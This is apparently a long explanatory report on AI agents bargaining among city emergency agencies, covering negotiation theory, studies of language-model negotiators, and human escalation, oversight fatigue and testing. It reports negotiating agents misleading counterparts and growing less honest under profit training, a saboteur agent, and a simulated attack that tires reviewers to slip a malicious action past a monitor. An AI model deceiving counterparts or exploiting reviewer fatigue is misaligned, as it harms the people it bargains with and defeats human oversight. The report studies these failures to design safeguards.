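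Delay usually hurts one side more than the other, and this affects the split even if nobody delays. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 with a model in which two parties take turns making offers. Suppose each round of waiting shrinks the fire service's gain by 20 percent and transit's by only 10 percent. If both reason perfectly, they settle immediately. The fire service accepts only about 36 percent of the surplus if it makes the first offer, and 29 percent if transit does, because it would not get more by holding out.

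Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational parties. The delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible surplus, depending on how costly waiting was.

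The researchers' instructions told these agents how patient each side was supposed to be. That setting explained 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could account for. A principal can therefore choose how patient its agent is, regardless of how much waiting would really hurt the principal. The fire service could tell its agent to act as if it had all evening. But if transit did the same, both agents might hold out while the surplus disappeared, so the agencies should probably specify this setting in their agreement.

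### Two fair-minded agents that can't agree

Suppose the agencies learn that heat will destroy the cable after 30 minutes whatever they decide. Nash's solution is still 25 minutes, because the limit removes only options the agencies weren't going to choose.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. Without the limit, each side could have gained up to 30, so they gain equally and the cut comes at 25 minutes. With the limit, the fire service could still gain 30, from a cut at 10 minutes, but transit could gain only 20. The fire service therefore gains one and a half times as much as transit, 18 to 12, and the cut comes at 22 minutes.

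| What counts as fair | Cut without the limit | Cut with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Gains in proportion to each side's best case (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 25 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Equal gains | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Equal final results | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Largest total | Any time | Any time |

Transit can reasonably object to losing three minutes over a limit it would never have reached. A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can reply that transit's prospects have become worse and that a fair deal should reflect this. Their solution also guarantees that a side never ends up worse off because its own options have improved, which can happen under Nash's. However, their solution gives the fire agent a reason to exaggerate the danger to the cable, because the 30-minute limit gains it three minutes.

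If the fire agent follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and the transit agent wants equal results, their proposals are eight minutes apart, though neither asks for more than it considers fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest example, two agents each choose B or S. They score 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. B gives the highest total, and S gives equal results. Tossing a coin between the two gives the highest product, because the agents then average 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for B or S alone. All three choices are defensible, but the agents get nothing if they insist on different ones.

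Stastny and colleagues measured this damage by training agents separately, then pairing them in a game about collecting coins on a grid. The pair earns the highest total by always picking up certain coins together, but one player profits more from these coins. Some agents learned to maximize the total. Others learned to avoid inequality as well, by letting the disadvantaged player take some coins alone. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by either standard, pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 and 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 in one arrangement and 0.12 when the players swapped standards.

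The difference probably depends on which player held which standard. Nobody minds if the advantaged player is willing to give up coins that the other never tries to take, but if the disadvantaged player takes coins that its partner's standard doesn't allow, the partner may see this as cheating. Some agents in the experiment punished moves based on a different idea of fairness.

Pairs did better, scoring between 0.69 and 0.95, when at least one agent was flexible, meaning it could accept either standard. But a flexible agent paired with a rigid one follows the rigid agent's standard, and Stastny and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If one agency makes its agent flexible, the others therefore have a reason to make theirs rigid.

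The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs and couldn't discuss what was fair. Language models can discuss it, but this takes time, and each side still has a reason to argue for the definition of fairness that suits it. The agencies should therefore choose one definition before a crisis.

### The Pacific Northwest experiment

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most similar to the feeder dispute. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, gave two AI agents, both running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, control of the same equipment on a simulated local power network.

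The researchers added two diesel generators, three solar installations and two batteries to a standard test network with 123 connection points. They studied the 19th hour of the day. One agent's goal was to keep costs down, which meant running both diesel generators at full power (0.6 megawatts) and drawing 0.3375 megawatts from the batteries. The other agent's goal was resilience, so it preferred to save the diesel fuel and charge the batteries at the same rate.

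Poudel and colleagues compared three ways of settling the dispute:

1. In *bilateral negotiation*, the agents exchanged offers and reasons directly.
2. In *structured mediation*, a third AI agent collected their proposals, weighted them and suggested compromises.
3. In the *procedural* version, an ordinary program did the weighting with a fixed formula.

The formula rewards an agent for moving toward the other. In every round, the program calculates

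consensus = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the agents' current proposals and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Both weights start at 1. After that, an agent's weight is

w = (distance from its opening proposal to the last consensus) / (distance from its current proposal to the last consensus).

On the feeder, suppose the fire agent opens at 10 minutes and the transit agent at 40, so the first consensus is 25. The fire agent then moves to 15, while the transit agent stays at 40. The fire agent's weight rises to 15/10 = 1.5, and the transit agent's stays at 1. The new consensus is (1.5 × 15 + 40) / 2.5 = 25. A plain average would have been 27.5, which would have left the fire agent worse off for conceding first.

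An agent can exploit this formula, though, by exaggerating its opening proposal. When two agents bargain over a single number from opposite sides, the weights always cancel out, so the consensus stays halfway between the opening proposals however much either agent concedes later. The transit agent could move the result to 30 by opening at 50. When agents bargain over several devices, one can shift the consensus by conceding on the devices it cares less about. The cost agent did this by giving up diesel power and holding out for battery power. The published instructions told it to open with its true optimum, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent exaggerates.

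Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each version and illustrated each with one trial chosen at random. In the bilateral trial, the agents agreed after 5 rounds to run no diesel and draw 0.235 megawatts from the batteries. This fully met the resilience agent's goal on diesel and gave the cost agent about 70 percent of its goal for battery power. The mediated trial took 9 rounds. The procedural trial reached no agreement in 10 rounds because the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge and conceded less and less. The program then imposed its last weighted average. One trial of each version can't show whether bilateral negotiation is usually faster than mediation.

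The averages over all 20 trials are more informative. Scores range from 0 (an agent's worst possible result) to 1 (its best).

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Halfway between the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat meeting halfway. Bilateral negotiation did best overall and consistently reached deals that neither agent could have improved without hurting the other, but its results varied widely between trials and often favored one agent. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. Their conclusion about fairness must be based on the individual trials, because the two agents' average scores are furthest apart under mediation.

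This is good evidence that language-model agents can find a useful trade in a technical dispute without revealing their full objectives. But all 20 trials repeated the same hour on the same network, so the variation between them measures the model's unpredictability, not how the methods would perform in different emergencies. The agents' planning tool also guaranteed that their positions would keep getting closer, and a battery allows intermediate settings that an open-or-closed switch does not.

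The stakes were also unusual. In the published instructions for the mediated version, the researchers warned the cost agent that it would "not be considered in the future" if it didn't reach agreement within ten rounds. This makes failure look worse to the agent and probably makes it more willing to settle, but a city couldn't credibly threaten to ignore its fire service.

### How language models bargain

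Other recent studies tested language models in markets, mostly on prices rather than power lines, and found several behaviors that would matter on the feeder.

AI agents can mislead the other side in a negotiation even when nobody has told them to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by having them haggle over groceries, often with one side knowing the other's limit. Another model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. For all five models, the better-informed agents scored between about 1 and 1.3.

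Knowing the other side's limit didn't help the agents. When a Claude Opus 4.7 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer got 69 percent of the surplus and the seller 28 percent. Game theorists would expect the opposite. The uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's real limit about two thirds of the time, and the informed agents gave way, apparently because they knew a deal was possible. Similarly, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents deceived by default, and that explicitly allowing deception produced more fabrications but no more wins.

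Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. It got better deals but became less honest, although they never rewarded dishonesty itself. In one version, the trained seller's average price was more than the item was worth to the buyer. When they trained a single model to play both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals and produced less total value. A transit operator that trains its agent to win as many minutes as possible could get the same results.

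AI agents sometimes accept deals they should refuse. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, while the strongest models never did. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini in a five-party negotiation game. The model accepted deals below its own walk-away value in about two thirds of games with its reasoning mode off, and in 15 percent with it on. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that older models sometimes overspent their users' budgets. The software that enforces an agent's limits should also reject such deals.

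**Taking the first offer.** *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which shopping agents received proposals from competing businesses. The agents chose whichever proposal arrived first 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third when hiring contractors. The result shows a preference for speed more clearly than a loss of quality, because an agent that takes the first acceptable offer loses nothing if the later ones are no better.

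Newer models still show related biases. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly favor whatever comes first, and *PriceBench* (2026) holds that a model must pass a test for the first-proposal effect before its real preferences can be measured. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that moved second made opening offers close to the other side's first offer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents quickly worked out what the other side valued but made little use of it, so final deals mostly followed the opening offers.

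If the regional pool's agent had the same tendency, the agency with the fastest connection would get the generator. The pool could prevent this by collecting requests for 20 seconds and shuffling them before its agent reads them. For the feeder, a 20-second delay would reduce the surplus of 30 points by 1, which seems acceptable.

**Losing to stronger models.** In Zhu and colleagues' tests, more capable models consistently got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found the same with real belongings. In December 2025, AI agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees, without checking with them, and closed 186 deals. In parallel runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median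 price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

The employees with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and those with the stronger agent rated theirs 4.05. A small transit operator with a cheap agent might therefore lose several minutes in every dispute and still report that the arrangement was working well.

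The more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu found that the more capable of two OpenAI models took the larger share, but that this pattern didn't hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's best model created plenty of value but was the weakest seller against rivals' models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results. A city therefore can't make bargaining fair just by giving every agency a model with a similar general ranking. It would have to test the agents against each other in both roles.

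These findings suggest that the agents' bargaining skill should affect the division as little as possible. If the agencies have chosen a definition of fairness and can verify the facts behind each side's scores, a short program can calculate the 25 minutes, regardless of whose agent opened first or argued better. The agents would then be more useful for finding options that nobody has proposed, such as cutting only the section of line beside the building.

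### What makes a deal hold

Suppose the agents agree that transit will cut power to the line after 25 minutes. The fire service pulls its crews back and waits. At minute 25, transit still has a train moving, so it keeps the line live until minute 31. Transit has gained six minutes by breaking its promise, and the fire service can't recover the time it lost.

The usual reason to keep a promise is that the parties will meet again. Suppose the fire service stops trusting transit, and this costs transit 3 points in every later crisis. Transit also cares less about losses that are further away. If it values a loss one year from now at 0.9 of the same loss today, and there is a crisis every year, the future losses are worth

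3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 27.

That is far more than the 6 it gained. But if a crisis comes only once in twenty years, the next loss is worth 3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.36 today, and all later losses bring the total to about 0.4. Transit then gains by breaking the deal. It would break even if crises were a little under four years apart. Citywide blackouts are usually rarer than that, so the agencies need a stronger reason to keep the deal than the prospect of meeting again.

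A *binding commitment* removes the agents' choice to back out. As soon as they agree on 25 minutes, they could send the utility a joint instruction that neither could cancel alone, telling it to open the switch at that time. This is the best protection for the feeder because it doesn't depend on catching or punishing anyone afterwards, but it works only if the utility carries out the instruction.

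The commitment can also kill people. If a train breaks down at minute 24, the passengers need the power more than the fire service needs the promise kept. The commitment should therefore include an exception, but transit could abuse one for "danger to passengers" every time. A better exception would require evidence that transit can't easily fake, such as a track sensor showing a train between stations, and would delay the power cut by a fixed number of minutes instead of canceling it.

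Anthropic wrote after its experiment that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet." City agencies can sign their own agreement before there is a general law, listing which of their agents' messages bind them. The agreement also has to name somebody who can enforce it.

*Records* take little effort to keep, and the other remedies mostly depend on them. Without a shared log, the fire service may not be able to tell whether transit broke a promise or a train broke down, and its agent may retaliate for the wrong reason, as agents did in Stastny and colleagues' coin game. But a log doesn't deter anyone unless breaking a promise has consequences. Without them, transit could break its word, have the breach fully recorded, and still keep the six minutes it gained.

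*Penalties* can remove the incentive to break a deal. Transit gains 6 by breaking one and expects to lose only 0.4 later, so the penalty must exceed 5.6. If investigators can prove only half of all violations, it must exceed 11.2. Instead of risking a fine, an agency could deposit some of the tokens it normally spends on road closures and shared repair crews, and forfeit them if it breaks a deal. Losing those tokens would hurt its ordinary business without leaving it short in the next emergency.

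Everyday business can also make a good reputation valuable again. Suppose transit makes 50 small deals a year with the fire service, and breaking a promise makes each one worth 0.1 less to transit. That loss of 5 a year is worth 45 at the same discount rate, so transit no longer gains by cheating. This works only if the fire service treats transit differently in routine matters after a crisis, which both might find petty.

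Agents also have to act on each other's reputations, and they don't always do so. In the game by Sarker and colleagues, the same five agents negotiated 20 projects, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each project, the other four rated how much they trusted each of their fellow agents. By the fifth project, they ranked the saboteur as least trustworthy in 82.5 to 100 percent of these assessments in the main setting.

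Yet the ratings alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. Between 47 and 64.5 percent of negotiations still failed, although every project had a deal that all four honest agents could have accepted and passed without the saboteur. Some honest agents held out for better terms even from partners they trusted. Others took the saboteur's refusal as proof that a proposal was doomed, and voted against it too.

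Explicit advice on how to use the ratings helped one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, raise its deal rate by up to 23 percentage points compared with having no ratings. With the same advice but uninformative ratings, the gains were smaller or disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash often judged the others more accurately but benefited less. An agency that gives its agent a reputation score should therefore also tell it how to use the score, and check that it follows those instructions.

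The agents needed about five negotiations to identify the saboteur reliably. With one crisis every twenty years, that would take most of a century, and the agencies would have replaced their agents many times by then.

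## Bringing in human decision-makers in time

Some decisions are too serious to leave to agents, even when the agents have a rule for them or have negotiated a deal. Agents have to *escalate* these decisions, which means passing them to a person or body with the authority to make them. Officials can examine only a few decisions a minute, so agencies have to be selective about what agents escalate.

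### Which decisions need a person, and which person

An agent should escalate an action to a human if nobody could undo it before it does harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work once an agent has done something irreversible. Whether an action can be undone safely can also depend on timing. For example, the pool can recall a generator while it is still on the truck, but recalling it an hour later may put an underground station back in the dark with people inside.

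People should also decide trade-offs between lives and property and conflicts between legal duties. An agent can calculate an answer to either, but only with weights that an accountable official should set. Reid and colleagues would also have people decide on actions that are new or in which the agent has little confidence, which in a blackout could be most actions.

| Decision in the substation example | Who makes it |
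|---|---|
| Which convoy uses the corridor for the next eight minutes | The agents, under the agreed rule |
| Whether to let a row of shops burn to keep up the water pressure near an apartment block | The fire service's incident commander |
| Whether to give the bus operator the addresses of disabled residents despite privacy rules | The fire service's duty officer, using guidance its lawyers wrote beforehand |
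| Whether to cut the feeder while a train is between stations | One person whom the utility, the fire service and transit chose beforehand |

The feeder is the hardest case because no official outranks all three organizations. The organizations have to delegate their authority over this one decision to a single person, since two people with equal power could deadlock just as the agents did. That person also needs a deputy. The utility's shift supervisor already controls the switch and would be fastest. An independent officer would have less reason than the supervisor to favor keeping customers connected, but a private utility might have to grant that officer power over the switch by contract.

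Air traffic controllers deal with a similar problem where two sectors of airspace meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which controllers can immediately override an AI recommendation in their own sector and are responsible for stepping in when an incident threatens at its boundary. Supervisors watch several sectors and move work away from overloaded controllers. A city could copy this by having one person decide about the feeder and another watch how many decisions are waiting.

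### Why escalation fails under load

Suppose the agents raise 100 requests a minute and the staff can clear 60. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the staff. If it concerns a train four minutes from the platform, the answer comes 16 minutes after the train arrives.

Even 60 requests a minute is optimistic, because each of the 20 officials would have to decide one every 20 seconds. If they took a minute over each request, they would clear only 20 a minute, the queue would reach 2,400 after half an hour, and a new request would wait two hours. A queue that long would put officials under pressure to approve requests without reading them.

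During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests faster than its staff could answer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but if one car in ten requested help in the same minute, each person would have about four requests to answer at once. Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo usually comes to that point. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven driverless vehicle companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's inquiry, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in.

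Agencies can shorten the queue in several ways. The figures below use the same 100 requests a minute and 20 officials, and the shares are invented.

| Remedy | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 34 officials can keep up. With 40, a backlog of 1,200 takes an hour to clear. | The city needs trained people within minutes. |
| Group similar requests | If 50 requests ask the same question, one answer covers them and 51 decisions remain. | A wrong answer applies 50 times. |
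| Rank by urgency | 10 urgent requests a minute get almost immediate answers. The rest wait 24 minutes after half an hour. | Every agent gains by calling its request urgent. |
| Approve in advance for named conditions | If the conditions cover 45 requests, 55 remain. | The conditions may overlook something important. |
| Let agents decide reversible matters | If 70 requests are reversible, 30 remain and officials can spend 40 seconds on each. | Many small acts can add up to one that nobody can undo. |

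Ranking changes who waits but doesn't shorten the queue, so it works best after other remedies have removed most of the requests. Of those remedies, letting agents decide reversible matters removes the most here and gives officials more time for the decisions that need them.

Approval in advance is the best option for serious decisions that come too fast for anyone to review. For example, the three organizations could let the utility's agent cut the feeder without asking when track sensors detect no train between stations and the fire is within 50 meters of the line. Officials would still make the decision, but they would make it before the fire, when they have time to consider it.

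Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents, or bring in more reviewers. City agencies would have to list beforehand which agents can safely pause, because an agent moving passengers out of a tunnel can't.

### Approval without real review

An official can also keep up with the queue by approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this problem in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6 percent of these commands. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50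 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check its default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they had far less reason to pay attention than a fire officer does. Still, the drop from 17 to 5 percent is worrying for any control room that plans to send officials dozens of requests in a row.

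*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how reviewer fatigue affects safety. In one version, a simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and to one in five from the 65th onward. An automated guard scores 125 difficult actions for risk and chooses which to send to the reviewer. If it sends all of them, 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 42 percent if it sends only the riskiest 64 percent. With a reviewer who stays fully alert for 50 requests, 39 percent get through if the guard sends everything, and 22 percent if it sends only the riskiest 72 percent.

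Turan's simulation involved no people, and its result follows from an assumption about how quickly reviewers tire, so the percentages don't apply to a real control room. The assumption may even be too generous to reviewers, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The model is still useful for showing how harmless requests can tire reviewers. A transit agent that asks about every bus diversion uses up attention that an official will need for the feeder. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker deliberately tires reviewers by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sends most routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time with 50 harmless actions.

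Better interfaces and more experienced staff help less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a fault.

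*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, some of which came with wrong suggestions that the radiologists believed were from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. For a decision as serious as the one about the feeder, the official could look at the facts and choose before seeing the agent's recommendation.

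It also helps to ask people to approve plans instead of single steps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Stronger opinions about plans may explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists reviewing plans before agents carry them out and flagging irreversible actions as possible controls.

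*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) tested having operators review search plans for a drone swarm. Operators who planned the search by hand covered 94.8 percent of the area on average, and they sometimes left gaps as they tired. A language model planning directly covered 71.3 percent, and its results varied widely. The researchers' system covered 92.3 percent without human feedback and 96.2 percent when operators reviewed and briefly corrected its plan. The gain over manual planning is small compared with the variation between trials, but the operators had much less work.

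### How many agents one person can supervise

How many agents one person can supervise depends heavily on how often each agent needs help. In a wildfire simulation described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft while taking radio instructions. They managed even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two approached at once from distant places.

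In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots use a mixed-reality headset showing a miniature city to supervise up to 15 drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could keep track of 5 to 10 drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts. A pilot who waits for alerts will miss any problem that doesn't trigger one.

Other studies suggest both higher and lower limits on how many machines one person can supervise. *GURU* (2026) cites field research in which one person supervised 100 robots, though their workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a controlled study in which operators did worse supervising three ships than one. An advising agent may help a little. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could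 manage 7.54 drones with its advice and 6.83 without, although confidence is a poor guide to performance.

Sudden changes in workload also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of moving drones and asked for the color of one that had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After a small decrease, people still felt some of the earlier strain. The participants were online volunteers watching seven-second videos, so this is only weak evidence about control rooms, but it suggests passing agents to a standby official a few at a time.

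The time available to respond may matter more than numbers. In the ship study, whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond made a material difference. *Foundation models on the bridge* also cites early experiments with highly automated river vessels, in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple situations. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, conclude from research on remote supervision that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, often stronger than experience. A city could therefore set a minimum response time for officials of perhaps 60 seconds. If less time remained, the agent would take its default action and tell the official what it had done.

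This research doesn't closely match a city emergency. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. The drones and ships in these studies also worked for one operator. An official deciding about the feeder would get conflicting advice from agents that each have a reason to persuade, and weighing that advice is probably harder than watching the same number of drones.

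### What agents do when nobody answers

Agencies should choose a default action deliberately rather than accept whatever a supplier has built in, not least because the default also affects each side's bargaining position. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, drones that the pilot isn't flying carry on with their work, hold their position or return home. Agents in a city have similar options, and they can also yield to a named agency. The table shows what happens if every agency uses the same default and the links between them fail.

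| Default action | Road corridor | Feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Convoys halt where they are. If they are already in the corridor, they block it for everyone. | If "stop" means cutting the power, a train may stop in the tunnel. If it means touching no switches, as under MPAC's freeze, the line stays live beside the fire. |
| Continue | Each convoy keeps to its own route. If both had chosen the corridor, they jam it. | The trains keep running, and the fire crews have to stay away from the line. |
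| Yield to a named agency | Fire engines take the corridor and buses take the detour. The corridor may sit empty if no engines come. | Naming the fire service cuts the power, and naming transit keeps it on. |
| Return to the last agreed plan | This works well if both agents have the same recent plan. | The utility cuts the line at the agreed time, even if a train is late. |

Yielding is the best choice for the corridor. It needs no messages, both sides know the result beforehand, and the worst likely outcome is a slow trip for the buses. A time limit can reduce unnecessary waiting. For example, buses could use the corridor if no fire engine has entered it for five minutes and their drivers can see that it is clear.

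No default is safe for everyone on the feeder, and mixing defaults is worse, because a default that is sensible for one agency can be dangerous for another. Suppose the last agreed plan was to clear the tunnel by 6:40 p.m. and cut the line at 6:45, and the links fail at 6:30. The fire agent returns to the plan and tells its crews at 6:45 that the line is dead. But the utility's default is to leave its switches alone, so the crews could bring water next to a live line. If the utility does follow the plan, but transit's default is to keep trains running until somebody tells it to stop, a late train loses power in the tunnel.

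The agencies can prevent both accidents without communicating. Fire crews can treat the line as live until a utility worker at the scene has tested and grounded it. If trains need five minutes to get through the tunnel, transit can stop sending them in at 6:35. A train could still break down in the tunnel at 6:39. The agencies could agree that if the utility hasn't heard that the tunnel is clear, it will wait until 6:55 and then cut the power regardless. Crews would know to work from the far side of the building until then, and transit would know when it has to start walking passengers out. Someone in the building could die because of the ten extra minutes, so the principals have to decide themselves how long the utility should wait.

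Agents also need to be able to detect when the default has started. If the transit agent can receive messages but not send them, it may treat the link as working after the fire agent has stopped relying on it. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) discusses a related problem in a design for nuclear control rooms, where an agent that has timed out may still appear available and others can mistake its silence for agreement. Hildebrandt suggests showing when each agent last received information, and having agents send an explicit "pass" message when they have nothing to add. The same timestamps would let the feeder official see whether a recommendation is based on current tunnel conditions or on those from three minutes ago.

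### Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose the utility's agent proposes cutting the feeder at 6:45. The transit agent agrees because its data show no train in the tunnel. A tired official, handling the 280th request of the evening, approves the cut. But a train is still inside, and a passenger dies in the evacuation.

Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable the way an employer can with an employee. The official who approved the cut is the obvious person to blame, but this is fair only if the official had enough time, accurate information and a real opportunity to refuse. Richard and colleagues describe a military scenario in which the AI system's speed, not the number of staff, determines how many items each officer must monitor. When officers approve almost everything, the system is effectively making the decisions. Richard and colleagues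 therefore consider it essential to measure how often people reject recommendations and to record why.

The agencies could divide responsibility according to what each controlled. The transit operator would answer for reporting the tunnel as empty. The organization that runs the control room would answer for sending one person 280 requests. The official would answer for the decision if the facts were right and there was time to consider them. Suppliers would answer to the agencies under their contracts. A court might divide responsibility differently, but this division gives each organization a reason to fix the problems within its control.

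Requiring approval from all three agencies as an extra safeguard could make matters worse if each official assumes that the other two have checked the tunnel. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, list unclear responsibility for "who approved what" among the small uncertainties that can grow into safety problems. With one named decision-maker, everyone knows whose decision it is, and the other agencies can still supply facts and object.

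Investigators will need a record of what the official saw, how long the official looked at it, how many requests came before it, and what would have happened without an answer. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organization cryptographically sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature stops the organization from later disowning its account, though it doesn't prove that an action took place.

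### How much autonomy to allow in the first minutes

The case for letting agents act alone is strongest at the start of an emergency, when requests arrive fastest, the fewest officials are at their desks, and those officials still need time to understand what is going on. For the corridor, a fairly good decision in one second is better than an excellent one in five minutes. If the links are down, no official can respond, so the choice is between an agent's judgment and a fixed default. Agents can do useful work in such conditions. *GURU* describes a US military research program in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

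However, the agents know least at the start, when reports are incomplete and often wrong. Agents running the same software can make the same mistake all over the city before anyone notices, as the robotaxis did. Anthropic's automated check did well on clearly dangerous commands, but the feeder decision is difficult because both choices are dangerous. Early autonomy can also make people less effective when they step in later. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. An official who takes over after ten minutes would have to work out what the agents had done while dealing with the fire.

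On balance, agents should have considerable freedom in the first minutes over decisions that officials can reverse later, such as those about roads, bus diversions and moving crews to staging areas. The named person should still decide about the feeder, and the default should apply if that person can't be reached in time. To make the handover easier, each action could expire after, say, 15 minutes unless an official renews it, and the agents could send the official one short account of everything they have done instead of a queue of separate requests.

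Officials will also lose their skill at making these decisions if agents handle all the ordinary ones. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some for people. In the substation city, dispatchers could settle every tenth road conflict themselves on quiet days, so that they can still do it when the agents stop working.

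## Testing the arrangement and reviewing it after a crisis

The agencies need to test their agents together, under the same rules that will apply in a real emergency, before the agents act in one. After an emergency, the agencies need to find out what happened and change the rules if necessary.

### Why testing each agent alone isn't enough

An agency can test its own agent thoroughly and still miss a deadly failure. On the feeder, for example, the fire and utility agents' default actions can each be sensible alone but dangerous together. Each would pass a test of its own default, and only a test that includes both agents would reveal the danger.

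*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing each agent separately can't rule out such failures in general. The proof constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but together form a system that is unsafe on some inputs. The pair is artificial, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Reid and colleagues add that failures between agents often develop over several rounds of interaction, so testing an agent with one question at a time will generally miss them. They recommend testing all the agents together in a closed environment, with each configured as it will be in use. An earlier guide by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describes how agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs and reinforce each other's errors.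 The guide covers agents within one organization, which is an easier case than a city's.

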